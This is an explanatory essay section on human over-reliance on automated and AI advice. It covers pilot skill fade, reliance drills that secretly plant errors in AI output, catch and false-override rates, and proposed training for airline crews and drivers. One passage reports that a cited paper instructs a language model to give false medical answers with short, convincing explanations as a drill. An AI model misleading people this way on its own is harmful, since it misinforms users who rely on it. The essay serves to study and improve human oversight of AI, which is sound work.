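Operators need their own answer to compare with the machine's, so the skills that matter most here are mental ones. Casner and colleagues found that mental skills fade faster than the skill of handling the controls. Their 16 pilots could still scan instruments and fly by hand reasonably well, even though only two reported practising regularly or sometimes with all the automatic aids off. The pilots then flew an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without the flight management computer, which normally navigates, and only one made no significant error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, and six failed to fly the published heading after aborting the landing.

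The pilots had all learned this kind of navigation thoroughly, but none had kept it up. Their minds wandered from the flight about 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more also made more errors. This correlation among 16 pilots can't show that mind-wandering caused the errors, but it fits the idea that following along with the automation maintains the skill.

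The pilots also had trouble with a failure that made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning sounded. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. The first officer at Abidjan also failed to add thrust. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training may cover only a few familiar failures, in which case more hours of the same practice would not help.

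Crews can practice their mental skills without switching off the automation. Airlines already expect pilots to check the computer's starting point for a descent with a rough calculation of their own. If pilots did this calculation before looking at the computer's answer, the routine check would also give them practice at catching errors.

### Planting errors in real work

A person's performance in a simulator may be a poor guide to how they perform in routine work. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing people at work by secretly adding mistakes to the AI assistance they use. People pass the drill if they notice and reject the mistake. Accepting it may be a sign of over-reliance.

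The proposal has five steps. The organisation chooses a mistake that matters but isn't obvious, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm afterwards and helps people who failed. In the proposal's example, doctors use an AI system to draft emails to patients. The software inserts a small medical error in about one email in a thousand, and blocks the email if the doctor tries to send it. The doctor learns of the mistake at once. Doctors who fail repeatedly could take a course on checking AI output, and if failures are widespread, the organisation could change how it uses the AI.

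Airports have tested their X-ray screeners with fake threats for more than two decades. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was fake, whether or not they spotted it, and the system records the result. The fakes also give screeners practice with objects they would otherwise almost never see.

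Drills with planted errors are harder to run for AI advice than for baggage screening. A doctor who misses a planted error may act on it, while a screener who misses a fake gun only lets through a harmless bag. Experts can also disagree about whether a diagnosis is wrong, but a gun in a bag is plainly a threat. Finally, screeners look for the threat themselves, whereas a drill with AI advice tests whether people will doubt an answer they already have.

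Hunter and colleagues accept that some drills would be too dangerous. They advise more caution where time is short, decisions are irreversible or there are few other safeguards, and they would confine nuclear command drills to a training environment. Strain might matter most in these settings, so drills at work can't replace simulator tests for emergencies. A dispatcher might also assume that a strange recommendation is only a drill and fail to report a real fault, so dispatchers should report strange recommendations even when they suspect a drill.

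Drills can lower trust below what the system deserves. If an AI system makes two errors in every thousand outputs and a drill adds a third, staff see 50% more errors than the system makes. Telling them afterwards which errors were planted should help. Hunter and colleagues also worry that drills could make people anxious at work or drive them to use unmonitored AI tools instead.

Staff may learn to recognise the drills too. The paper shows how to make a language model mislead medical students by instructing it to give a false answer with a very short, convincing explanation. If every planted answer is unusually short, students will learn to distrust short answers. An organisation could avoid this by copying mistakes the system has actually made and changing them often.

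Drill records are also less useful for judging individuals than for deciding whether a department needs a different system or more time. A doctor who sends 10,000 AI-drafted emails a year would encounter ten planted errors, and catching seven of them would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Fifty such doctors would encounter 500 planted errors, enough to estimate the department's catch rate to within about four percentage points if the doctors are much alike.

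Nobody has yet shown that drills reduce over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues suggest a randomised trial with about 150 medical students, comparing no AI, AI advice, and AI advice with one or two planted errors followed by feedback. The best indirect evidence is Reichenbach's experiment, in which students who had seen the aid fail once were much less likely to follow its wrong advice later.

### Teaching too much suspicion

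Training that focuses on failures can lead people to reject good advice. In Reichenbach's experiment, trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure. It recovered slowly while the aid worked correctly but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that people often underestimate an imperfect decision aid, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and so give each error too much weight.

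Feedback doesn't necessarily teach people to match their trust to an aid's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants got immediate feedback on how well they were doing with an aid whose reliability changed over time. Their trust fell overall and didn't follow the changes.

Training that helps operators catch wrong advice can also make them reject correct advice, and even a small increase in these rejections can cancel a large gain in the catch rate. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases, and training raises the share of wrong outputs that operators catch from 40% to 70%. That stops six more errors per thousand decisions. If trainees also overturn six more of the 980 correct outputs, they add as many errors as they stop, and the training brings no benefit unless the errors they now catch are more harmful than the ones they add. Suspicion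 is the right response to a very poor aid. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time may be worse than none, and an organisation should withdraw such an aid instead of training people to resist it.

Any test after training therefore has to measure both the catch rate and the false override rate. Suppose 100 pilots each receive 20 correct recommendations and only one wrong one, to avoid putting them on alert. If 70 pilots reject the wrong one, the catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of 60% to 79%. If the 100 pilots together also overturn 30 of the 2,000 correct recommendations, the false override rate is 1.5%. The catch rate alone would suggest that the training worked. But at these rates, pilots using a system that is wrong in 2% of cases would make about 21 errors per thousand decisions, one more than the system would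 make alone.

Some of the correct recommendations in the test should look wrong at first, such as diverting to a distant airport when fog is about to close a nearer one. Otherwise almost nobody will reject correct advice, and the test won't detect operators who are too suspicious. An untrained group should take the same test, and both groups should repeat it with new cases after six months to show whether the effect of training lasts.

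False overrides are harder to measure during ordinary work, because someone has to work out afterwards whether the AI was right. An organisation could have experts review a random sample of overruled recommendations.

### A training cycle for airline crews

The cycle below is for crews who are about to start using an AI adviser, such as one that recommends diversion airports. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

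| When | What crews do | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Learn what the adviser does not take into account | Mostly judgement, since explanations have had mixed effects |
| First simulator session | Meet one wrong recommendation and one missing alert without warning, then go over the evidence they could have used | Experiments with students; the step to pilots is judgement |
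| Same session | Receive good advice that looks odd, and learn afterwards that it was right | Judgement, to limit excess suspicion |
| Later sessions | Face the same kinds of error in new forms and at unexpected moments | Small simulator studies of airline pilots handling other failures |
| Once they do this well when calm | Repeat it with graded stress, such as alarms and less time | Evidence from novices that stress training improves flying, not that it improves catching errors |
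| On ordinary flights | Work out their own answer before looking at the computer's, and sometimes navigate without it | Good evidence that unused mental skills fade; how often to practise is judgement |
| Every six months | Take a short test of both rates, separate from the formal check | Judgement |

Many pilots already visit a simulator every six months, so the six-monthly test fits their schedule. An airline should report the results for the whole fleet and not use them to discipline individuals, partly because one wrong recommendation per pilot reveals almost nothing about that pilot. Crews who feared for their licences would also have a reason to reject any doubtful advice, which would raise the false override rate.

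### A training cycle for drivers

Ordinary drivers get almost no formal training in driver assistance, and buyers of used cars may never speak to a dealer, so any lesson would have to come through the car. A carmaker could keep lane centring off until the driver had completed a ten-minute simulated drive on the central screen while parked. The simulated car would steer and brake well for most of the drive and then fail to brake for a stopped vehicle. In a second scenario, it would drift out of its lane. The student experiments support showing failures and covering each kind separately, but it is unknown whether a lesson on a small screen would carry over to a motorway.

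The lesson should also show the car correctly braking in an emergency, so that drivers don't respond to the lesson by switching off a feature that protects them. The next step should be a short drive on a quiet road with an instructor who asks the driver to say what the car might miss. Both recommendations are judgements. A staged obstacle on a closed track would be more realistic, but the track study by Russell and colleagues found only a slight improvement in drivers' attention after a surprise.

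The car could repeat the simulated failure after about three weeks. This timing has some support, because drivers in the Boston study who were careful with the automation at first were much more distracted by the third and fourth weeks. Nobody has tested whether a reminder at that point would help. Another lesson should follow any software update that changes what the car can do. The car should never plant errors on a public road, where missing one could kill someone.

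If a lesson worked as well as the early failure did for Reichenbach's students, it would cut the share of drivers who fail to react by a little over three-quarters. On the Volvo track, that would have reduced the crash rate from 28% to about 6%, or one driver in 16. Carmakers therefore can't rely on training to make up for a car that doesn't brake.
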